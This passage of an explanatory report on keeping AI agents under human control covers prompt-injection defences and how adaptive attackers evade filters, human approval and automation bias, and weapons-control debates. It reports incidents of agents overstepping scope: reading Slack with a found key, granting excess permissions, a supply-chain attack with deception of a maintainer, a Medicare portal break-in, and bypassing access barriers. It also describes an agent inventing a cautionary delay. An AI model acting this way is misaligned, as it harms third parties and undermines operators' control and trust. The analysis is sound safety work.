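| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacker's strength mattered a great deal. When the attacking agents ran on any of the three Flash models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacks in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. A hospital that buys a robust agent this year will later face attackers using next year's models.

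The figures probably understate how well a finished product would resist attack, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google places around its models. In a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, a version of their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the scenarios, the attacking model and the number of attempts all differed.

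### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that inspects text and blocks whatever it classifies as hostile. It is easy to install because it leaves the agent's model unchanged, but it does not protect against hostile text it fails to recognise.

Suppose the hospital's agent receives 10 hostile documents a day and the filter catches 95% of them. On average, 15 get through every 30 days. If each document has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that the filter catches all 300 in that time is about one in five million. The filter would have to catch 99.97% of hostile documents to let through only one a year.

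Only some of the documents that get through will hijack the agent. If the model obeyed 8.5% of them, the worst rate in the contest, an attacker would gain control about every 24 days, compared with about every 13 months at the best rate, 0.5%. These figures are rough because the contest rates include many clumsy drafts that a serious attacker would never send.

The calculation also favors the filter because it treats each document as an independent attempt. An attacker who has found one wording that passes can reuse it in all ten documents each day, so 300 documents rather than 15 get through in 30 days. When Nasr and colleagues let their attacker see the filter's score for each text, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Many of the texts that passed were not obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to stop them would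 also block a lot of innocent material. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

Other studies also find a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though its size varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the most successful attack against each of several defences on a small Qwen model, and reports an average success rate of 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. *PIArena* (2026) reports that defences which work on one set of tests often fail on another. A buyer who sees "95%" in a product description should therefore ask which attacks the vendor tested and whether those attacks could adapt.

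### Separating planning from reading

Developers can also keep untrusted text away from the part of the agent that decides what to do. In a simple version, a planning model sees only the operator's request and writes out the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns the information the plan needs. Ordinary code then carries out the steps. David C calls the 2025 paper on CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, one of the first major publications on defence by design.

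At the hospital, the analyst might ask the agent to find last night's failed logins and block the accounts behind them. The planning model writes a plan to open the log, extract the account names, and block each account. A log entry with an order to disconnect server 12 now has no effect, because the planning model never reads the entry and no step in the plan disconnects anything. If the code enforces this separation, the protection is guaranteed even when the entry completely deceives the reading model.

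The guarantee covers the steps but not the information used in them. A hostile entry may still cause the reading model to return the name of the intensive care consultant's account, which the agent then blocks. Developers can reduce this risk by labelling each piece of information with its source and forbidding certain uses of it. The separation is also harder to maintain for open-ended work. If the analyst asks the agent to deal with whatever it finds in the logs, nobody can write the full plan until the logs have been read, and any model that revises the plan based on them is exposed to the attacker again.

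### Limiting what the agent may do afterwards

Another approach assumes that the attacker will sometimes deceive the agent and limits what he gains. David C reports a simple version from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. If an agent reads a log entry that any outsider could have written, it can then do only what an outsider is allowed to do. It can't disconnect server 12, even if the entry is convincing and nobody recognises the attack.

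Applied strictly, however, the rule removes much of the reason for having a security agent, whose job is to read hostile material and act on it. The hospital could let one agent read the logs and recommend actions while a person or another agent carries them out. The recommendation would have to be limited to something like a machine's number and a reason from a fixed list. If the reading agent writes a free-text report for a second agent, the report can include the attacker's words, and the second agent becomes the confused deputy. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the field's priorities.

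A limit can also apply to what leaves the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements with more than 20,000 attacks aimed at making a model reveal secrets. The attacker was an AI agent that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which inspected each reply before the user received it, let no secret out in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest to write when developers know exactly what must not leave. A check that distinguishes a justified disconnection of server 12 from one that an attacker wanted is much harder to write, because the command is identical in both cases.

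Researchers have tested most of these outside limits less severely than models and filters. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* sets out a procedure for testing them more severely, with targets that include CaMeL and Progent, another system that restricts an agent's actions. In this procedure, the attacker knows the policy, adapts to it, and may also try to trick the person who approves actions. According to the 2026 paper, it is still unknown whether such defences would hold against a strong attacker or fail as earlier ones did. There is good reason to expect them to do better, because persuasive text has no effect on a program that doesn't interpret it. But developers can still leave gaps in a policy, and an attacker who knows the policy will look for them.

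### Whether anyone expects a solution

Neither the NCSC's post nor the main laboratories' statements promise a complete fix. David C thinks there's a good chance that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way developers mitigated SQL injection. In a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser, quoted in Fortune (2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it is not a problem one solves and then moves on from. In May 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries, including the NCSC and the American agency CISA, issued joint guidance on the "careful adoption" of AI agents (CISA, 2026).

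They differ more on what to do about it. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* reports that OpenAI is optimistic it can keep reducing the real-world risk by finding and fixing attacks quickly. The improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 supports this. David C puts more weight on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do, and Kurakin and colleagues also conclude that developers should not rely on hardening the model alone. A falling rate of successful attacks may be good enough for a browser that millions of people use for ordinary errands. It is a weaker defence for an agent that can cut off a ward's monitors, because a determined attacker will keep trying and one success may do permanent harm.

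David C also recommends watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Failed calls give less warning if the attacker can rehearse elsewhere, as GPT-Red did on a simulated vending machine before it approached the real one. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool. By that standard, the hospital could reasonably let an agent read its logs, but not disconnect machines based on what it reads.

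## Human approval before the system acts

If a hospital won't let its security agent disconnect machines based on what it reads in a log, the agent can propose the disconnection and a person can decide. Any of the five forms of control can include this approval step, and organisations often turn to it first because it makes clear who agreed. Whether it also gives them control depends on what that person knew when she agreed and what would have happened if she had refused.

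### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the system does nothing without a person's consent or direct control. For example, an agent asks an analyst whether to disconnect a server, and the server stays connected unless she approves. With a human on the loop, the agent disconnects the server while the analyst watches, and she can step in. Her intervention is a stop order or an override, and it can fail in the same ways as any other.

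An agent that needs a person's approval and one that acts unless a person objects behave differently when nobody responds. If the analyst is away from her desk, the first waits while the intruder keeps moving, and the second cuts off a hospital ward's monitors. The better default depends on whether delay or a wrong action would do more damage.

Some arrangements that look like approval are actually supervision. If the agent notifies the analyst that it will act in thirty seconds unless she objects, she is on the loop, because the agent will act even if she does nothing.

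Whether a system counts as having a human in the loop also depends on how much a single approval covers. US military policy classes a homing missile as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, if a person selected the target, even though the missile guides itself there. An analyst who approves "contain the intruder" likewise approves only a goal, and the agent may then issue twenty commands that she never sees.

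### What approval needs to count as control

A reviewer needs the competence to judge a request, real power to refuse it, and enough time to understand it before the chance to act has passed. The reviewer also needs more information than the agent's own account of what it wants to do. For example, if a request to take server 12 offline includes evidence of an intruder but doesn't mention the hospital ward that depends on the server, the analyst will approve it and the patients will lose their monitoring. An attacker who has deceived the agent also controls part of what the reviewer reads, so the reviewer needs an independent source, such as a map of which machines serve which wards.

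A competent approver can tell a good request from a bad one, including in the unusual cases where the agent is confidently wrong. She has real power to refuse only if the software enforces her refusal, as it should enforce a stop order, and her employer accepts it. If a manager complains about every delay and never asks about an approval, she will learn to approve.

Meeting one of these conditions makes another harder to meet. A fuller explanation takes longer to read, and a hospital that sends every request to its most competent analyst leaves her less time to review each one.

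### Meaningful human control over weapons

Diplomats and lawyers have argued about these conditions for longer over weapons than over any other use. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that its operator may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where.

Roff and Moyes start from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for delegates to UN talks. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without cognitive clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense, so having a human in the loop is not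 enough.

They list four key elements of human control:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is mainly a sign that governments still have to agree on a definition. The British organisation Article 36, which Moyes manages, wants human control over each attack, while others apply the term more broadly. Roff and Moyes also accept that "timely" intervention may mean picoseconds in one system and days in another, and that a machine may intervene instead of a person. A safeguard that acts in picoseconds may work very well, but no person is exercising judgment at that moment. A reviewer who will be blamed for a mistake has a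 reason to pay attention, but she still can't consider facts she was never shown.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control Over Weapons "Meaningful"?* (2019), give the person three roles: to catch malfunctions before they hurt anyone, to be someone who can bear responsibility, and to ensure that a moral agent decides whether to kill. They use the roboticist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale of human control. At the first and highest level, a person deliberates about a target and starts the attack. At the second, a person chooses from a program's list of targets. At the third, the program chooses a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program chooses a target and a person has a limited time to veto it. At the fifth, the program attacks with no human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the top two levels the default, with exceptions for cases such as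 defence against incoming munitions.

Approval is only the third step on that scale, and some research suggests that the difference between the second and third steps matters in practice. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) report research in which people were far more mentally engaged when they searched for something themselves, and supervisors did better when they felt actively involved. A reviewer who has to choose among several responses to an intruder must at least compare them, while a reviewer who is shown only one can approve it without considering alternatives.

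Boulanin and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), break human control into four questions. The first is who is in control, which could be the operator, the commander of the attack, or people elsewhere in the chain of command. The second is what they control, which could be the weapon, its selection of targets, or the consequences of the attack. The third is whether they exercise control only until they activate the weapon or also while it operates. The fourth is how they exercise control.

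In one view of human control, everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack should control how the weapon is used in that attack and what effects it has. On this view, control begins with design and continues through testing, deployment and use, but decisions at earlier stages can't replace judgment about the particular attack. For example, a general who approved the weapon a year earlier would not have known that a bus would be on the road on the day of the attack.

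The report proposes three kinds of measure for keeping a weapon under human control. People can restrict the weapon itself, for example to military objects such as tanks, a fixed area and a limited time. They can control its surroundings by keeping civilians out. They can also supervise it and intervene. Approval belongs to the third kind, and the report warns that a human supervisor usually can't be the only safeguard. It cites a staffing formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads, plus one safety officer. A single drone with one payload therefore needs three people, whereas many plans for autonomy assume one person will be in charge of many machines.

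### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States instead requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. A 2018 US government white paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level may differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Human judgment covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and need not mean manual control.

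The advocacy group Article 36 says meaningful human control requires a person to control each attack, whereas US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 lets a commander exercise judgment by deciding to deploy a weapon that then selects its own targets. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does. It requires senior officials to review certain types before development and again before fielding, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

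The directive is more specific about testing. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or seek further input from its operator. Testers must check this in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. These requirements are useful for any agent with dangerous powers, but the directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, such as autonomous systems that attack computer networks.

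Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. That set a deadline of 3 September, so the 2023 wording may soon be replaced, if it has not been already. The memorandum also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours an update and warns that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

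Pentagon targeting guidance revised in April 2026 already describes a future shift away from human approval, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The guidance says that current systems have a human in the loop who initiates actions, while in future systems AI would initiate actions and humans would monitor them. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. These statements can both be true, since the guidance is about the future and the official was describing the present.

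International talks have not settled on a standard either. A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the member states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

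Campaigners had wanted more. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, based on elements the experts had already drawn up. The ICRC regretted the result and pointed to an October UN resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a few objections can block a mandate. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, says Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules.

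### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both people aboard. The Patriot, an air defence system, tracks flying objects by radar and classifies them by how they move. It can fire automatically, but in this case the battery's crew decided to launch.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives a board of inquiry's findings on how a Patriot missile crew shot down a friendly aircraft. The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

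A human was in the loop, but the inquiry found weaknesses in each condition for real approval. The crew had little time, and the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. They also had poor information. The system's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles found anywhere in the world rather than the threat from Iraq, and the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still in transit. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably also failed. The crew had completed their training, but it had focused on generic threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. They were free to hold fire, but had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

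Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Pentagon's Defense Science Board criticised the system's largely automatic operation, in which crews had learned to trust the software, and recommended more operator involvement. The Tornado case suggests that this helps only if operators can question the system's output. John Hawley, who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, describes an operator without adequate training as "a warm body at the system's control station". Drawing on his work, Boulanin and colleagues say that operators need to know how the system works, where its limits are, when experience shows that it needs extra scrutiny, and how to handle rare cases, and that they have to keep practising.

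### Six failures in military agents

The Patriot crew could at least assume that the system would carry out their decision. Sahoo (2026) argues in *The Controllability Trap* that military agents built on language models weaken that assumption because they interpret orders, make plans and form their own beliefs. The paper describes six failures and ties each to a capability that older automation mostly lacked.

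| Failure | Capability behind it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | Following orders in ordinary language | The agent understands an order differently from the operator, perhaps because an enemy has planted false context |
| Correction absorption | Replanning over many steps | The agent accepts a correction but fits it into its old plan, so little changes |
| Belief resistance | Building a lasting picture of the world | The agent gives its own evidence more weight than the operator's authority |
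| Commitment irreversibility | Chaining tools together | Small, individually authorised steps add up to something irreversible |
| State divergence | Operating alone for long periods | The operator's picture of the agent falls out of date, and her corrections no longer make sense |
| Cascade severance | Coordinating with other agents | One compromised agent makes the others defensive, which makes them look compromised too, until people lose control of the group |

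Commitment irreversibility is the most direct threat to step-by-step approval. The analyst may rightly approve moving a backup, then closing an old account, then deleting a temporary copy, without seeing that together these steps destroy the last usable copy of a patient archive. Sahoo proposes an "irreversibility budget", in which each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). When the total reaches a limit the commander set, the agent must stop for fresh authorisation. With a limit of 1, for example, twenty actions that score 0.05 each would trigger a review even though none looks serious. The method depends on scoring the actions correctly, and the score for deleting a copy depends on how many other copies are left.

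Sahoo combines the budget with five other measures into a "control quality score", which equals the lowest of the six. As the score falls, software outside the agent reduces what the agent may do. Between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, the agent may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 it may take no autonomous action.

Sahoo argues for the six failures from what agents can do, but does not measure how often they happen. The paper's main example is an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data that leads three drones to believe an important target is nearby. The commander tells them to disregard it. Two comply, while the third acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The control quality score drops to 0.58, the drones lose permission for irreversible actions, and the commander resets the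 third drone's beliefs.

The numbers are illustrative, and Sahoo says that the measures still need empirical calibration. The calculation is also inconsistent in how it scores the share of a correction that takes effect. At the start of the mission, it uses the share, 0.92, directly as the score. When the third drone disobeys, it divides the share, 0.4, by a target of 0.6, which gives a score of 0.67. Without that division, the overall score would be 0.40, on the border of a stricter level at which the drones need explicit authorisation for every action.

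The staffing is also optimistic, since Murphy and Burke's formula would require 17 people for eight drones with one payload each. Sahoo lists operator workload as a limitation and suggests that AI might handle routine monitoring, but the commander would then depend on a second system to alert her when the first needs attention. Sahoo also warns that an enemy could fake signs of trouble to force drones into a restricted mode. Any system that halts for approval has this weakness, because an attacker who can trigger enough requests can stop the work.

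### How often users approve a software agent's requests

With the arrival of software agents, human approval is now used in ordinary offices as well as command posts. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks its user before it changes files or runs most commands. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the company reports that users approve 93% of these requests.

Most requests from a coding agent are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But approving becomes the usual response, which makes a dangerous request easier to miss. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

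Experienced users often seem to move from approving each action (in the loop) to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong (on the loop). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. This approach may be sensible for a programmer who can restore yesterday's code, but it suits the hospital's agent much less well, because nobody can interrupt a disconnection that takes a second.

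Another way to reduce fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic reports in *Beyond permission prompts* that confining the agent to certain files and network connections cut the number of requests by 84% in internal use. The agent acts freely within those limits, so a request now signals something unusual. However, the figure doesn't measure whether users judged the remaining requests any better.

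### Why reviewers agree with wrong advice

Even a reviewer who reads every request may defer to the system. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, and the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

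The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to about 46% when the suggestion was wrong. Experience helped, but even this group got more than half of those cases wrong despite looking at the evidence themselves. The radiologists had no time limit, whereas the Patriot crew had a minute. But the experiment was small, and a simulated reading session lacks the consequences of a real diagnosis.

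Reviewers who know a little about AI may be worse at checking it than those who know nothing. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat reluctant to rely on it, those with slightly more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore make reviewers trust a system more without teaching them when to disagree with it.

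Reviewers may also miss harmful requests because such requests are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Reviewers who have approved hundreds of harmless requests have good reason to expect another. Reading a request is a different task from searching an image, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

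### Four hundred requests in a shift

Suppose the hospital requires the analyst to approve every action its agent takes, and the agent makes 400 requests in her eight-hour shift. If she takes no breaks and does nothing else, she has 72 seconds for each. Suppose also that 1% of requests should be refused and that she notices half of those. The number of harmful actions that pass is

400 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.

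Two harmful actions a day may be tolerable if the agent is sorting email, but not if either could cut off a ward's monitors. The hospital would also struggle to see the problem in its records, because every action in the log has a name beside it however careful the reviewer is, and approval rates differ little. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, the analyst approves 99.5% (if she refuses nothing by mistake), and someone who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100%.

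A second reviewer who also notices half of the bad requests would reduce the number approved to one a day if the two made their mistakes independently. They probably won't, because both read the same explanation from the agent, and a request that misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

Asking for approval less often gives the analyst more time for each request, but this helps only if the harmful requests still reach her. Suppose the hospital automatically allows 300 actions that appear harmless. She now has 288 seconds for each of the remaining 100, and with the extra time she notices three-quarters of the harmful ones. If all four harmful actions are in her queue, she misses one on average. If the automatic rule wrongly allows one of the four, she misses an average of 0.75 of the other three, so 1.75 get through in total, hardly better than before.

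An attacker who has hijacked the agent can make it submit another 400 harmless requests, cutting the analyst's time to 36 seconds per request. He can also place the harmful request near the end of her shift.

The hospital can measure how many bad requests she catches by planting known ones in the queue and blocking the software from carrying them out. Sahoo proposes a similar method for drones, using small test corrections that an agent can't distinguish from real ones. Twenty planted requests a month would give only a rough estimate of her detection rate, but they would show whether she was catching most of them or almost none. They would also give her a reason to expect that the next request might be bad.

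## Implicit control: limits nobody spelled out

A reviewer can judge only the requests that reach her. For everything else, the agent has to infer the limits of its order, because no order includes them all. When the analyst types "Take server 12 off the network", she doesn't add that the agent should leave server 13 alone, keep the patient records intact, and avoid cutting off the whole floor. She would find it absurd to type these limits, and most of them don't occur to her. Under implicit control, she relies on the system to supply them.

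### Targets, means and side effects

Some unstated limits concern targets, the machines, accounts and people a task covers. Others concern means, as when the analyst wants the server disconnected but doesn't want the AI system to trick a technician into giving up his password. A third kind concerns side effects, which are changes the task doesn't require, such as a ward left without monitors or a temporary account left open.

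An agent can work on the right task and still exceed unstated limits on its methods or permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on a model it released in September, gives examples from simulated coding work. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. It looked inside the running service, found a secret key in the settings, and used the key to read Slack messages. The target was reasonable, but nobody had agreed to this method. In another, a user wanted an hourly helper that would repair failing tests and merge the repairs under certain conditions. Astra built the helper but gave it every available permission across three connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions. This left the user with a standing program that had far more power than its job required.

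OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish and an overly permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats anything the user hasn't clearly prohibited as allowed. Implicit control requires the model to do nearly the opposite.

In the hospital case, the agent correctly infers an unstated limit when it moves patient monitoring to a standby server before disconnecting server 12. Suppose it moves the monitoring but then shuts server 12 down instead of just disconnecting it. Shutting down a machine erases its working memory, and some traces of an intruder exist only there. The hospital may then be unable to find out how the intruder got in or what he copied. The agent protected the patients but missed another unstated limit, which any investigator would have taken for granted: it should preserve the evidence.

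An agent can also invent a limit. It notices that server 12 carries patient data, concludes that nobody would want a clinical machine disconnected during the day, and schedules the disconnection for two in the morning. The hospital has no such rule, and the analyst doesn't want the delay. The intruder has the rest of the day to spread, while the agent reports that it is handling the order safely. People may overlook this failure because it resembles caution. In compliant control, by contrast, the rule exists and someone can look it up.

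### Why security work is hard for common sense

In most jobs, an agent can tell from an action itself that it is off limits. An assistant that books hotels doesn't need an instruction not to break into the reservation system. In security testing, the action is not enough to go on. A tester with permission to probe a network looks for weaknesses, tries to get in, and copies a file to prove that she could, and a criminal does the same things. Only authorisation separates them. It depends on an agreement between organisations, and the agent cannot confirm it by examining the machine it is attacking. An address one digit away from the last on the client's list may belong to a different company and look identical from outside.

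An agent ordered to attack also has to infer how far the usual restraints are lifted. If it is told to break into a practice network, it has to conclude that breaking in is acceptable here but that deceiving a stranger to get help with it is not. If the developer has trained it to refuse anything that looks like an attack, it may assume a limit that nobody set and refuse the work its client ordered. If an evaluator removes the filters to see everything the model can do, more depends on the model's own judgment about the limits of the job.

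That sense is of little use when the agent is wrong about its surroundings. OpenAI (2026) describes a test in which Irregular, a security firm, told models that they had no internet access and asked them to find hidden information in a simulated environment. A configuration error had left the environment connected, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. A model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Anthropic found four incidents in which evaluators had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access when they were online. Its search of other transcripts, including a closer review of 9.2 million, found nothing else as severe. Such errors therefore seem to be rare, but an agent that believes it can reach only simulated machines has no reason to hold back.

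### Nineteen actions outside a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious failure in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. This time, AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose because the agents needed to download tools. It had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

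AISI was relying on implicit control. According to OpenAI, the task prompt named the networks in scope and listed several systems as out of scope. The prompt did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet, though AISI meant them to attack only the practice networks. AISI had not forbidden deception either, because it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions.

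In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorized. The most serious came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, which tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project and to deceive a real maintainer into approving it. The agent crossed unstated limits on both targets and means, since it went after people unconnected to the test and tried to deceive them.

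Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6-Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models accounted for none in their 44 runs combined. These counts should not be treated as failure rates. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

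The difficulty of the task probably contributed. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to the agent unless it went beyond the intended scope, and AISI says there is good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI already knew that models looked for unintended routes, since it had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations a week before the alarm.

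Other people's caution prevented much of the possible harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff then ended every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided.

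How much this implies for ordinary use is debatable. Developers normally keep the classifiers on when they offer these models to the public, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It is also unclear when the agent understood that its targets were real. Still, many businesses give agents internet access and unintentionally assign them tasks that cannot be done as described. Because a cyber classifier looks for hacking, it would give little protection against an agent that oversteps in another way, such as by sending a supplier a contract that nobody asked it to send.

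### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI then built a simulation to test how readily OpenAI's newest model would do something similar. In each run, the agent faced a difficult security challenge, learned that earlier attempts had failed, and found what looked like an internet connection left on by accident. Other language models produced all the responses to its actions, so it could not reach a real system. The cyber classifiers were again turned off.

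Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack corrupts software to reach the people who rely on it. GPT-5.6-Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

The wording of the task made a large difference. In results that OpenAI published earlier in September, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the stated scope did not mention the internet. When AISI reworded the task to rule out the internet more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). The 12% and the 29.2% evidently come from different sets of runs, so it is safer to compare results within each set than between them. Stating a single limit cut the violation rate by about 97%, so most violations happened because the order did not state the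 limit, although the 2 in the reworded runs broke a limit it did state.

In a subset of runs where Astra was more likely to overstep, its written reasoning considered scope every time. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that it justified its actions by claiming that the attack was not dangerous or that nothing prohibited it. Asking the agent to "think carefully about scope" may therefore not prevent the attack.

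The simulation may have affected the results. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in them. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nobody could be hurt, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour on a live network. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers took out-of-scope actions after wrongly describing parts of their surroundings as simulated, so a model's belief that its target is fake is a weak safeguard.

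Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into AISI's hardest practice network in all 12 attempts. AISI had planted no route into that network, so the model had to find its own. This result measures skill, not restraint, but unstated limits matter more as skill increases, because a more capable agent can reach more things that nobody thought to exclude.

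In late September 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Help Net Security reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Breaking in was unacceptable even if a user had asked for Medicare statistics and the portal was therefore a legitimate target. If the task had nothing to do with Medicare, the agent also missed a limit on which systems it should target.

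### Benchmarks of exceeding a task

OpenAI has built several tests of whether a model will go beyond its task. One places the agent in an office setting just after it has hit a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. The user has said nothing about the barrier, so the agent must infer that it should stop rather than look for another way in. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.6-Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the safeguards used with deployed models.

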